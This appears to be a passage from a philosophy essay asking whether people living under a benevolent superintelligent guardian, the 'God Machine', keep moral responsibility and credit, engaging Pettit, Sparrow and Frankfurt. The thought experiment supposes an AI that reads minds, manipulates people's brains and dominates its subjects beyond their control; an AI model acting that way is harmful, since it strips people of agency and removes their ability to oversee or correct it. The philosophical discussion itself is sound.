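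Luck quotes a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends. Pettit seems to have been thinking that human officials are too easily tempted by power. A guardian might be much harder to corrupt, but by Pettit's definition its subjects would still need some way to control it to be free.

### Credit under domination

Sparrow connects domination with responsibility. He writes that when we ask whether someone is acting freely, we are also asking whether it is appropriate to hold them responsible. If that were true of freedom in Pettit's sense, and the God Machine removed such freedom altogether, nobody under the machine would be responsible for anything, including the petty thefts it allows.

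Responsibility may require some kind of freedom, but it does not require freedom from domination. If the slave with the easy-going owner stole from his sick neighbour instead of looking after her, we would rightly blame him. His owner's unused power would not excuse him, because it would have nothing to do with why he took her money.

Sparrow also asks whether a person's choices are her own or reflect the will of another, and this question does bear on credit. He contrasts moral education with drugs or brain manipulation that might have the same effect. A teacher has to be ready to justify what she teaches, and her pupil may argue back and change the teacher's mind. Someone who manipulates a person's brain treats that person as an object. When the God Machine fills a man with revulsion at the murder he was planning, his restraint reflects the machine's will. The inspector's refusal is her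 own if the guardian leaves her alone, even though it dominates them both equally.

Domination could still affect credit indirectly by giving people worse motives. Slaves often flatter their owners, and people who lived under a superintelligence might do good mainly to stay in its favour. A good act done for that reason would have little moral worth, but the motive would be to blame for this. Someone who did the same good act for its own sake, next door and under the same guardian, would lose nothing. (It would be hard to flatter the God Machine in any case, because it could read the flatterer's mind.)

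Domination is therefore a separate problem, which Frankfurt's argument does not address. He argued that Black makes no difference to what Jones deserves. Even if he is right, that gives Jones no reason to put up with Black. Likewise, a nurse living under a guardian could deserve full credit for her kindness to her patients and still have good reason to vote against the guardian. She might even earn some extra credit for speaking against it in public, if she had no way of knowing how it would respond.
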